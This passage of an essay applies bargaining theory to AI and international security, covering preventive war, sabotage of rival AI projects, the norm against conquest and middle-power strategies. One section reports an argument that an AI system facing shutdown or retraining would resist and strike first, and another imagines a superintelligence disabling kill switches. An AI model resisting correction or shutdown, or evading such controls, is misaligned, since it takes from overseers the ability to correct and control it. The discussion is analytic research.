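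Secret AI capabilities could cause the same problem. To prove it can disable a rival's communications, a government may have to reveal the flaw it would use, which the rival will then fix. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* adds that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that nobody has experience of wars fought with them. A weak state may therefore resist because it doesn't know how far behind it is.

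### Why promises fail when power shifts quickly

War can also happen when neither side has secrets. A bargain may fail because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it, which is called a commitment problem.

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 1 now and another prize of 1 later, and both care about the two prizes equally. A war would settle who gets both and would cost each side 0.1. A is rising but has only a 0.2 chance of winning now, so B has a 0.8 chance. If B fights now, it can expect

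$2 \times 0.8 - 0.1 = 1.5$

If B waits, A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9. The most A can offer B to keep the peace is the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period, B could expect only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting, so if A dictates the terms by then, it will offer B nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B, less than the 1.5 it expects from war, so B attacks.

If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.4, B could still expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting in the second period, so A would have to leave B that much. Peace could then be worth 1.5 to B, and B would be indifferent between peace and war.

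The war is bad for A too, since A can expect only 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from it. Both sides would do better if B got 1.6 in total and A got 0.4, which would require A to hand over the whole first prize and then 0.6 of the second. But by then A would have a 0.9 chance of winning a war and could expect 0.8 from one, so it would have no reason to accept 0.4, and B knows this in advance. A's leaders may be sincere when they make the promise, but B has to consider what they or their successors will want when nobody can make them keep it.

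These numbers assume that the rising side dictates terms in the second period. Under Powell's own rule, the declining side can get everything the rising side wouldn't fight for. Peace could then be worth up to 1.2 to B when A's chance rises to 0.9, which is still too little to prevent war. B would be indifferent between war and peace if A's chance rose to 0.6, rather than to 0.4 as before.

Powell also gives a version that continues for ever, in which war destroys a fraction $d$ of everything at stake. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in A's chance of winning from one round of bargaining to the next. If both sides care enough about the future, war follows when

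$\Delta(1 - d) > d$

If war would destroy 10% of what the two sides are contesting, peace fails when A's chance of winning jumps by more than about 11 percentage points in one round. A jump from 20% to 90% is well over that limit. But if the same rise is spread evenly over ten rounds, it is only 7 points per round, and the two sides can stay at peace by adjusting the bargain as they go. A shift in power is therefore dangerous when it is fast compared with the time needed to renegotiate. If AI changes the balance of power within months, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate will be out of date before the parties sign it.

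Weapons that favour whoever strikes first are dangerous for the same reason. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. No bargain can hold if striking first improves a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, which would be 0.2 if each side's cost were 0.1. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, because Europe's armies had the same weapons in 1914 as in the peaceful years just before. He thinks it mostly leaves less room for agreement. A cyberattack that works only until the victim finds the flaw would reward striking first.

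Preventive war is far from inevitable. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it expected to lose that monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that American officials later considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that conditions like Fearon's are necessary but not sufficient for war, so chance partly determines whether a particular crisis ends in war.

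The commitment problem affects weaker states in two ways. A state that tries to close the gap becomes a rising power, and a stronger neighbour may attack before it succeeds, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A state that is already very weak would accept almost any terms, because it would gain so little by fighting. If B's chance of winning were 0.1 instead of 0.8, fighting now would be worth only 0.1 to it. A rising leader can stay at peace with such a state because the state cannot stop the leader's rise.

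Promises alone can therefore do little to reassure anyone about a coming AI advantage. Delaney considers whether the United States could commit itself not to overthrow China's government after gaining such a lead. He finds it hard to imagine what the United States could say or do beforehand that would still bind it once it had the lead and the usual international pressure no longer worked. One possibility he mentions is building the limit into the AI, so that it would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a new AI without that limit. But he thinks the United States may not want to restrict itself that much.

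### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence is in B's position, but it may have a less destructive option than war. It could stop the shift in power by sabotaging the rival's AI project, without having to defeat the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to restrain one another with the threat of sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed.

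The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly damage training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, a state could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply of data centres, then fire missiles at the data centres themselves, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff already exists between the AI superpowers, because data centres are so hard to protect. Hypersonic missiles can reach anything above ground. Building underground takes three to five times as long, can bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and doesn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. They think the standoff still needs care, so they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities,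 and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake. AI inspectors could report whether a site was breaking the rules without revealing its secrets.

Katzke and Futerman reached a similar view of the danger three months earlier. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if China believes this too, it has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid that risk only if China failed to see what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. They think reliable inspections could be enough to prevent a race.

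To test the argument, Delaney divides it into three claims and gives each a rough probability:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, but they show that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each of the three steps it depends on is fairly likely.

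Each claim faces serious objections. If nuclear weapons still protect China, it may not fear an American lead enough to attack. It may also expect to catch up by copying or stealing the technology, or decide that bombing American soil is too dangerous. And the United States might respond to an attack by spreading its AI training over many sites and carrying on, though that would take time, which China could use to catch up.

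Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is easy to recognise, whereas AI research speeds up gradually. Even with the recent speed-up at Anthropic, it would be hard to name the week in which a rival should have acted. The leader in AI could take many small steps, none of which looked worth a war. Delaney replies that unclear limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before NATO countries shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if they never shot any down. A state could also start with minor sabotage to show that it was serious.

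That reply works better for slowing a rival than for stopping it. Covert sabotage between great powers seems quite likely, since they already spy on and hack each other. There is much less support for the stronger claim that the threat of sabotage will reliably prevent any state from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence.

Even a successful standoff would help weaker states only indirectly. They would benefit if no single country could dominate the world, but few of them could sabotage a superpower's AI project themselves. Russia might be able to, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason to try than China because it has less hope of competing in AI. The standoff also wouldn't stop the United States or China from using its existing lead against a smaller country. Some small states might end up worse off. A country that hosted a superpower's data centres could become a target, and Hendrycks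 and colleagues say "small pariah states" should not get advanced chips.

### Trade between humans and AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies game theory to humans and AI systems with somewhat different goals. It assumes that the systems can plan and are powerful enough to do serious harm, but are not yet far stronger than humanity. If an AI company had a system whose goals overlapped with its own by 40%, and could instead have one with an overlap of 80%, it would want to switch off or retrain the first system. That system would have reason to resist, because it couldn't pursue its current goals after being switched off or retrained. Its resistance would give people a stronger reason to act quickly, and each side would do best by attacking first.

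This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whichever choice the other makes, but both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. The table shows how trade could change this, using made-up numbers for what each side gets.

| What this side does | The other side is peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stays peaceful, with no trade | 3 | 0 |
| Stays peaceful, and trades if the other side does | 7 | 0 |
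| Attacks | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against an aggressive one. With trade, mutual peace gives each side 7, so neither has a reason to break it. But attacking is still the better response to an attack. Trade therefore makes a stable peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side still has to believe that the other wants peace.

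Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue those who wrong them, as companies already can. An AI system might, for example, sell a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. A contract in which both sides only promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. But courts can enforce billions of small exchanges, and each one would give both sides a little more to lose from a war.

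Salib and Goldstein think other legal approaches would work less well. Threatening to punish an AI system achieves little if it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would protect the system while leaving people worse off, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. If a system owned property, it would have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter it. Salib and Goldstein don't think AI systems would need political rights such as the vote.

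The main objection is that AI systems may stop needing human partners. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines or $30 an hour proofreading. A person who proofreads half as fast produces $15 worth of work an hour. The system gains by paying the person $12 an hour to proofread while it designs medicines, even though it is better at both jobs.

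This works only while the system's time is scarce. If another copy of the system costs $1 an hour to run, nobody needs to pay a person more than 50 cents an hour for work done half as fast. Comparative advantage means that some trade remains worthwhile, but people may not earn enough from it to live on. People would also own land, power stations and chips that they could sell or rent to AI systems, but this property would make people more rewarding to attack. If trade in the table added 1 instead of 4, peace would yield 4, attacking would yield 5, and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

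Goldstein accepts that such models apply only to a middle range of AI power. Once one side is vastly stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting, which he compares to people stepping on ant-hills. AI systems would probably pass through the middle range while still improving, which brings back the commitment problem. People would have reason to act before the systems became too strong, and the systems couldn't credibly promise to keep trading once they no longer needed to. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, which would give both sides more time to adjust their bargain.

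## Rules and alliances that protect small states

The territorial integrity norm bans states from taking territory by force. If it holds back governments that would otherwise attack, it gives small states some protection whatever their own strength. But strong states may have accepted the norm only because they no longer wanted more land, in which case it would stop protecting anyone once they wanted land again.

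### How often states die

*The Return of Conquest* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, about a quarter of all states died violently. One state died about every three years in that period, when there were only about a third as many states as now. At the same risk per state, about one of today's 193 UN members would die each year. According to Fazal's *State Death*, nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer do.

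States have rarely died since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq briefly held Kuwait. Fazal also counts some occupations as state deaths, such as those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, though the United States claimed no land there. Strong states kept overthrowing foreign governments but usually left borders unchanged. For example, Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 and installed a government of its choice, but claimed only a few disputed islands.

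Before 1945, states were in the most danger when they lay between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will take the country in the middle, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone, which is another commitment problem. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after fighting China and Russia over it. Statistical tests show that buffer states like these were significantly more likely than other states to lose their independence, while a state's own power was only weakly related to its survival.

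Diplomatic recognition also mattered. African and Asian states that had only trade treaties with Britain or France died more often than states in Latin America and the Middle East, where those powers had embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened missions there. The lack of missions may have been a result of plans to take over these states, since a government has little reason to send diplomats to a place it expects to rule.

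Fazal attributes the fall in conquest after 1945 mainly to the norm against it, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then had the power to enforce. She also mentions the fear of nuclear war, the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, and trade, which let countries get resources without conquering anyone. In her account, some governments obey the norm because they value stability or fear punishment, and others because breaking it has become unthinkable. A third group has no territorial ambitions and would behave the same way without the norm.

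Safer borders did not always help the people inside them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbours out.

### Small seizures

The political scientist Dan Altman thinks the norm gets too much credit. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but that attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. According to an LSE article (2024), he counted 65 attempts of either kind between 1945 and 2018, a little under one a year. His book *Taking Territory* (2026) covers 175 attempts from 1918 to 2024, according to the New Books Network's summary.

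The usual method of taking territory has changed too. Altman's 2018 slides, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, describe three ways an armed robber can take a rich man's wallet. He can shoot the man and take it, threaten him until he hands it over, or grab it and bet that he won't fight to get it back. Altman calls the last method a fait accompli, and his example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. States that use it tend to choose places with few people and no garrison, so that the victim has little reason to start a war.

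Seizing an island rarely leads to war. Altman counted 36 island seizures between 1918 and 2018, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 led to one. No outside country fired a shot for the victim in any of them. But seizures elsewhere can lead to war. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought in 1999 after Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts at Kargil in Kashmir. Altman thinks a miscalculated seizure is probably the most likely way for a war with Russia or China to start.

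Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material or ethnic value of disputed land explains little about why states seize it. In their account, states more often seize land to be seen doing so, and the cause is often the career ambitions of military officers.

Altman concludes that governments are avoiding war rather than respecting borders. If they respected borders, seizures of small, undefended places should also have declined, and they haven't. This is good evidence against a general taboo on seizing territory, but weaker evidence against a rule that outsiders enforce only when the breach is large. The Economist reports that violent bids for territory in Altman's data fell from roughly one a year to almost none, which fits both avoidance of war and a rule of this kind.

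### Whether the years before 1945 were lawless

Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, disputes the contrast that defenders of the norm often draw with a nineteenth century in which states took what they could. The table uses counts by the political scientist Mark Zacher, reproduced by Goettlich. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that moved territory | Share that moved territory | Number per decade that moved territory |
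|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 2.2 |

After 1945, a country that fought over territory was much less likely to gain any. But territory changed hands through conflict about as often per decade as in the nineteenth century. Each state's risk of losing territory fell because there were many more states. Comparing the period after 1945 only with 1918–1945 makes the change look larger than it was.

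Goettlich's main evidence is that European states conquered no colonial territory from one another between 1815 and 1914, although they had fought over colonies in the century before and were brutally subjugating non-European peoples. In 1898, a few weeks after the Battle of Omdurman, a British force met a small French expedition at Fashoda, on the Nile. Neither side fired, and France withdrew after negotiations. France may have given way because Britain had the stronger navy, but power alone doesn't explain why Portugal, which could hardly have defended Angola against Britain, kept it until 1975.

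European governments treated one another as "civilised" and thought the rules they followed among themselves didn't apply to anyone else. Goettlich therefore thinks governments are more likely to change how they apply the territorial integrity norm than to abandon it. That could still be bad for small states, because great powers might go on respecting one another's borders while agreeing that the norm doesn't protect some of their weaker neighbours.

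If the norm against conquest protects weak states in general, its effect should be visible in poorer countries. Lemke's *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) covers only the developing world and finds that recognised states there did not become less likely to cease to exist after 1945. The risk fell only for territorial contenders, groups that control territory without recognition as states, as Somaliland has for most of the time since 1991. This is odd, because the norm is supposed to protect recognised states. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, thinks Lemke's findings fit a world of shared rules better than one in which only power counts.

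One possible reason for Lemke's odd result is that many of the developing world's recognised states before 1945 were in Latin America, where few states died, so the developing world's death rate could not fall much. The result still weakens Fazal's case, because the improvement she found may have come largely from Europe, where American troops and nuclear weapons were protecting borders over the same period.

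### Who wrote the rule against annexation

The legal ban on annexation, which is separate from the ban on war, forbids a state to acquire another state's territory by force or threats, even in a war it fought lawfully. Without this rule, a country that fought off an invader could keep any territory it captured.

The UN Charter of 1945 bans force against another state's territorial integrity except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, but it has no rule about who owns land captured in a lawful war. In 1946 the British lawyer Robert Jennings still thought the Allies would have had the right to annex Germany.

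Weak states did much to close this gap. Latin American governments had been trying to abolish conquest among themselves since 1810. At a conference of American states in 1889–90, every participant supported a text rejecting conquest except the United States, which resisted it. Newly independent countries in Asia and Africa took up the cause after 1945, and in 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that states must not recognise territory gained by force as legally acquired. Many of these countries disliked the borders that colonial powers had drawn, but they feared the wars that redrawing them would cause. "We agreed that we would settle for the borders that we inherited," Kenya's UN ambassador told the Security Council two days before Russia invaded Ukraine.

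So the rule did more than reflect what strong states already wanted. But Britain and the United States accepted it only after they had largely finished expanding, and they rejected many of the new states' requests for freedom from other kinds of interference. Weak states could also bend the rule when it suited them. India took Goa from Portugal by force in 1961, arguing that Portugal had no right to land it had conquered.

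### How other states enforce it

The mildest penalty is non-recognition, in which other governments refuse to treat conquered land as the conqueror's. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) describes how the Allies accepted Stalin's territorial gains, including the Baltic states, at Yalta and Potsdam. But the United States never formally recognised the Baltic annexation. This didn't force Soviet troops to leave, but when Soviet power collapsed in 1991, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could claim to be old states resuming their independence.

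Sanctions hurt a conqueror more when it depends on the countries that impose them. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves and cut much of their trade with it. But Russia had, in Emerson's terms, other ways of reaching its goals. It sold its oil to China and India instead and kept fighting.

Courts work best when both sides want a settlement. The International Court of Justice settled a long dispute between Bahrain and Qatar, for example. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ignored the order. The International Criminal Court could prosecute Russian leaders for the crime of aggression only if the Security Council referred the case, and Russia can veto a referral, as Fazal points out.

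The veto also limits the Security Council's power to authorise force. The Council could authorise the war that freed Kuwait because none of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) vetoed it. It can't do the same when one of the five is the invader. Although conquest is illegal, the UN often doesn't even condemn it, according to preliminary results reported by JCFA, an Israeli policy institute. Of the nearly 20 conquests since 1945 in the study, the Security Council or General Assembly condemned fewer than a third. The institute has an interest in the matter because Israel has itself annexed territory, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as a conquest.

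### Alliances and neutrality

South Korea had no defence treaty with the United States when North Korea invaded in 1950. It signed one in 1953, American troops have stayed ever since, and the North has not invaded again. The treaty is probably not the only reason, because South Korea also became much richer than the North and built a large army of its own.

Czechoslovakia's alliance with France failed in 1938. France had promised to help if Germany attacked, but at Munich France and Britain agreed to let Germany have the Sudetenland, the border region with most of the Czech fortifications. German troops were in Prague within six months. France still had the military power to fight, but its government didn't want another war with Germany for Czechoslovakia's sake.

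A government can make such a promise more believable with a tripwire, a group of troops too small to stop an attack but whose deaths would make it hard for that government to stay out of the war. Altman cites West Berlin as a precedent. American, British and French troops could not have held the city, which was surrounded by East Germany, but the Soviet Union never seized it. He adds that placing a tripwire can be a provocation, and that the risks may exceed the benefits for the United States. A tripwire also has to put people in danger, because losing a garrison of drones would put much less pressure on a government to fight.

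A neutral country between two rivals gives neither a reason to fear it, provided that both expect it to stay neutral. In 1839 five great powers promised to respect Belgium's neutrality. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain promised to fight whichever side invaded Belgium, and both stayed out. In 1914 Germany expected to defeat France quickly by going through Belgium, so it invaded despite the British guarantee. Britain declared war, and Belgium regained its independence in 1918, but Germany had occupied most of the country for four years.

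Switzerland stayed neutral through both world wars. Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium were also neutral in 1940, but Germany conquered all four that spring. The Swiss had several hundred thousand soldiers, mountains to retreat to, and rail tunnels between Germany and Italy that they could blow up. They also sold Germany weapons and bought its gold. Swiss neutrality probably lasted because Germany would have lost trade and a rail route by invading, and it already had both peacefully.

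### The tests since 2022

Ukraine had no defence treaty and, by 2022, no policy of neutrality. In 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but none of them promised to fight for it. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. That September it declared four more regions part of Russia, although it didn't fully control them. Allison, in *Russia's Case for War against Ukraine*, thinks the only comparable affront to international order in modern times was Iraq's annexation of Kuwait.

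Russia failed to subdue all of Ukraine because Ukrainians fought back and other countries sent weapons and money. It has had more success taking part of the country, and held about a fifth of it at the start of 2026. After four years, the two sides had together suffered up to two million casualties, according to Mihalache's May 2026 commentary *Crusade Against Norms that Prohibit the Use of Force*. In 2022 Fazal warned that accepting a limited conquest might do more lasting damage to the norm against conquest than rejecting a larger one. By spring 2025, in *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal thought the norm was already crumbling.

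The United States, which did the most to enforce the norm, has also begun to challenge it. President Trump recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. After returning to office in 2025, he threatened to take over Canada, Greenland, Gaza and the Panama Canal. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) argue in *Might Unmakes Right* that such threats challenge a principle dating from the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which most of the world's governments renounced war. In January 2026 Trump said he would not use force to take Greenland. Greenland belongs to Denmark, a NATO member, and NATO has no good way to respond to a threat from its own strongest member.

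Much recent violence would not break the rule against annexation. Mihalache describes two American wars against Iran, in 2025 and 2026, and forceful regime change in Venezuela, but no American annexation. Turkey has occupied parts of northern Syria since 2016 without claiming to own them. Even if the rule preserves a small state's borders, it may do little to help when a stronger state removes its government.

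The rule protects recognised borders regardless of who lives inside them, so it can even favour the attacker. In 2023, Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh, which almost every government already regarded as Azerbaijan's, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled.

### If one great power pulled far ahead

These protections need different things from the great powers, so an AI lead would not affect them all in the same way.

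| Protection | What it needs | If one power pulled far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recognition | Other governments free to refuse | Could continue, but the leader could punish those who refused |
| Sanctions | A conqueror that needs foreign trade | Would hardly hurt a leader that could supply itself |
| Security Council action | No veto | No change for a leader that already has one |
| Alliance with the leader | A leader that keeps its promises | Stronger against everyone except the leader |
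| Alliance with a rival | A rival able to fight the leader | Would lose most of its value |
| Neutrality between rivals | At least two powers that can each punish an invader | Would depend on the leader's goodwill |

Protecting small states doesn't always require a rough balance among great powers. When a coalition freed Kuwait in 1991, the United States had no equal, and the coalition had little to fear from the Soviet Union, which was close to collapse. Fazal traces the norm against conquest to American power and preferences. On that view, small states might be safer under one strong enforcer than between two rivals, and they would avoid the buffer state's problem. But they would all depend on the preferences of one government, which can change after an election, as the threats of 2025 show.

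A decisive strategic advantage could also remove a conquered state's chance of recovery. About half of the states that lost their independence by force after 1816 later regained it, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of which ones did. Resistance usually needed help from events elsewhere. Poland regained independence in 1918 only after all three empires that had divided it had collapsed or lost a war, and the Baltic states waited half a century for the Soviet Union to break up. If a conqueror could keep its lead permanently, conquered states would have no such opportunity.

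## What weaker states can do before the gap opens

Some weaker states have leverage over the leaders in AI today. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan produces most of those chips, and South Korea produces most of the fast memory that goes with them. By Emerson's rule, this leverage lasts only until the leaders find substitutes, so these states may have only a few years to trade it for something more durable.

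In June 2026 American allies saw how suddenly they could lose access to frontier AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign users of both Mythos and Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions but could impose them again.

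### Trading supplies, sites and money for access

Forethought proposes that middle powers bargain with the United States, which needs allies in its race with China. They would keep sending the United States chips and equipment and support it diplomatically. In return, the United States would let their companies use frontier AI on the same terms as American firms and give their armed forces comparable access. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU could all try this, but a country like Malawi could not, because it has little that AI companies need.

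Countries could also host data centres, buy so much AI that companies would lose heavily by cutting them off, or invest in those companies in return for guaranteed access. Faster permits and grid connections would probably do more to attract data centres than tax breaks. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, a year's delay to a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States costs more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. But data centres can become military targets. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, as Gupta reports in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026).

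Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers, would rather they made these deals with companies than with Washington. In Reed's interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), he argues that an unrelated quarrel could easily wreck an agreement between governments, whereas a company that relied on data centres abroad would lobby against a ban that made those centres useless. That is plausible, but American AI companies already had many foreign customers in June 2026, and the US government cut those customers off anyway.

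Middle powers also need some way to punish a broken promise. Forethought wants them to be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States denies them access, but admits that governments are far from considering this today. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests the milder threat of switching to open-weight models or to chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design. That threat works only while the alternatives are nearly as good as the best American models, which is also when losing access would do the least harm.

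Once one state had pulled far ahead and could build its own chip factories, these deals would not protect anyone for long. Forethought's most drastic idea for dealing with this is to give allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. But the United States would have to give other governments the power to wreck much of its economy, and a superintelligent AI might disable the switches before they could be used.

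Leicht suggests a cheaper measure, which is to stop foreigners from buying factories that AI will make more valuable. He thinks a country that sells a robotics factory for a few billion dollars now could give up its stake in the AI economy for decades.

### Siding with one superpower

A state can also support one superpower and hope to share in its success. Some writers call this the "vassal's wager". Almost any state can try it, and it requires little at first. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes alignment with an AI superpower among its four strategies.

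Relying on a patron protects a weaker state only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a ruinous war, and then treats its ally well. The ally has little influence over any of this. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, even Britain's special relationship with the United States began to erode when the Americans used their technological lead to demand concessions on trade and regulation.

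A state that relies on foreign technology can also lose control over its own military operations. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. Gupta notes that Ukraine had no way to compel him to activate it.

Staying neutral may be no easier. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a superpower that expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage will guard its best systems from third countries. A neutral country might then get good models from neither side. If one side later pulled far ahead, its allies and the neutral countries would have to rely on its goodwill.

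### Building a frontier model together

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that middle powers that want real independence have to compete at the frontier, and dismisses anything less as "sovereignty theatre". He estimates that a joint model would cost about $500 billion over four years. Ideally, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan would share the cost, each year spending roughly a third of 1% of their combined output. If only Canada and the EU paid, they would spend about half of 1% of theirs. Leicht expects the total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so starting two years late would bring it to about $900 billion.

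The project would work like a private AI company. Governments would pay for top engineers and enormous computing power, then mostly leave the project alone. Its members want to be independent of the United States, but the project would start out relying on American technology. It would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which the United States could refuse to export. At first it would also need American coding agents, because engineers without them would work much more slowly.

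Leicht thinks the coalition would have to threaten to hold back Dutch chip-making machines and Korean memory until the United States agreed to share chips. The United States could respond with tariffs or stop sharing intelligence.

Leicht doubts that any of this will happen, since he can't think of a treasury that would happily pay its share without a clear way to get the money back. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. If a government believes that only a $500 billion project would matter and that nobody will pay for one, it may not try anything smaller.

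The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes a club of middle powers that would pool research costs and try other routes to advanced AI, such as systems for robots, in case present methods reach their limits. It counts 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from the rest of the world. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the superpowers on its own, but that middle powers can keep some real choice by working together.

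Supporters of pooling often mention Airbus, which European countries created because none of them could compete alone with American aircraft makers. Airbus succeeded, but it took more than thirty years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a single year, and an AI project may not have that long.

A joint model would protect its owners even if every foreign supplier cut them off, as long as it kept up with the frontier. If it fell a year behind during a period of fast progress, it might be no better than an open-weight model they could have downloaded for free.

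### Pressing for a ban on superintelligence

Countries that can't win the race to superintelligence could form a coalition to try to stop it. Members would agree not to build superintelligence themselves. They would also stop exporting AI chips and equipment to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise in steps known in advance, from tighter export controls to a complete embargo. Under one draft agreement, members could treat the most dangerous research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

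The draft would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of the world's people, so that the first to sign wouldn't have to confront the superpowers alone. On the IMF's figures, the euro area and India together have 22.7% of the people and 19.6% of GDP, so adding Britain would meet both thresholds. Neither superpower would have to join at the start. The hope is that each would join eventually, because the embargo would also hold back its rival.

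Coalition members would lose access to much of the best AI, and the chip-making countries would lose their biggest customers. Both superpowers might retaliate. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance might put up with a total embargo for a few years. The coalition would therefore have its best chance well before superintelligence looked close, but that is also when governments would be least willing to accept these losses and risks.

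In Reed's interview, Leicht objects that "superintelligence" is too vague a term to base a ban on. He would rather ban closed loops in which AI improves itself, because governments could hardly monitor such a loop once it was running. But they might also struggle to detect one started in secret. He adds that an equal slowdown would hurt the United States, which has bet heavily on AGI, more than China, which is catching up in chip production.

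If the ban worked, no state could use superintelligence to pull far ahead. If it came too late, it would protect nobody.

### AI that refuses to attack other states

Forethought proposes a fallback in case middle powers lose their leverage anyway. While they still had some, they would demand that American superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could become as rich as it liked. Other countries would matter less in the world economy, but their citizens could still be rich and live free of American interference.

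The optimistic case is that the United States would gain safety from attack and the cooperation of other countries, and would give up very little because controlling those countries isn't an important goal for it. Trump's threats to take over Greenland and the Panama Canal make that last point harder to take for granted.

As Forethought points out, the AI's refusal binds the United States only if the United States can't undo it. A future president could order engineers to retrain the AI, switch it off, or build a stronger one without the rule. The army could destroy the data centres it ran on. To prevent all this, the United States would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently. Other countries would also find it very hard to verify that handover, because they would need to know who would win a fight between the AI and the government, and they couldn't learn that by inspecting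 the AI's training.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises the problem that each system would also have to refuse to help build successors that lack the rule. Developers can't yet make even a single system refuse requests reliably. A rule that nobody could remove would be dangerous in itself, since people might discover too late that they had written it badly.

A weaker version is more realistic. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their AI to behave, and the US government could require changes to these documents to be slow and public. The United States could still remove the rule, but if doing so took six months in public view, other countries would have six months' warning. That would help states with nuclear weapons or strong allies, but would be nearly useless to others.

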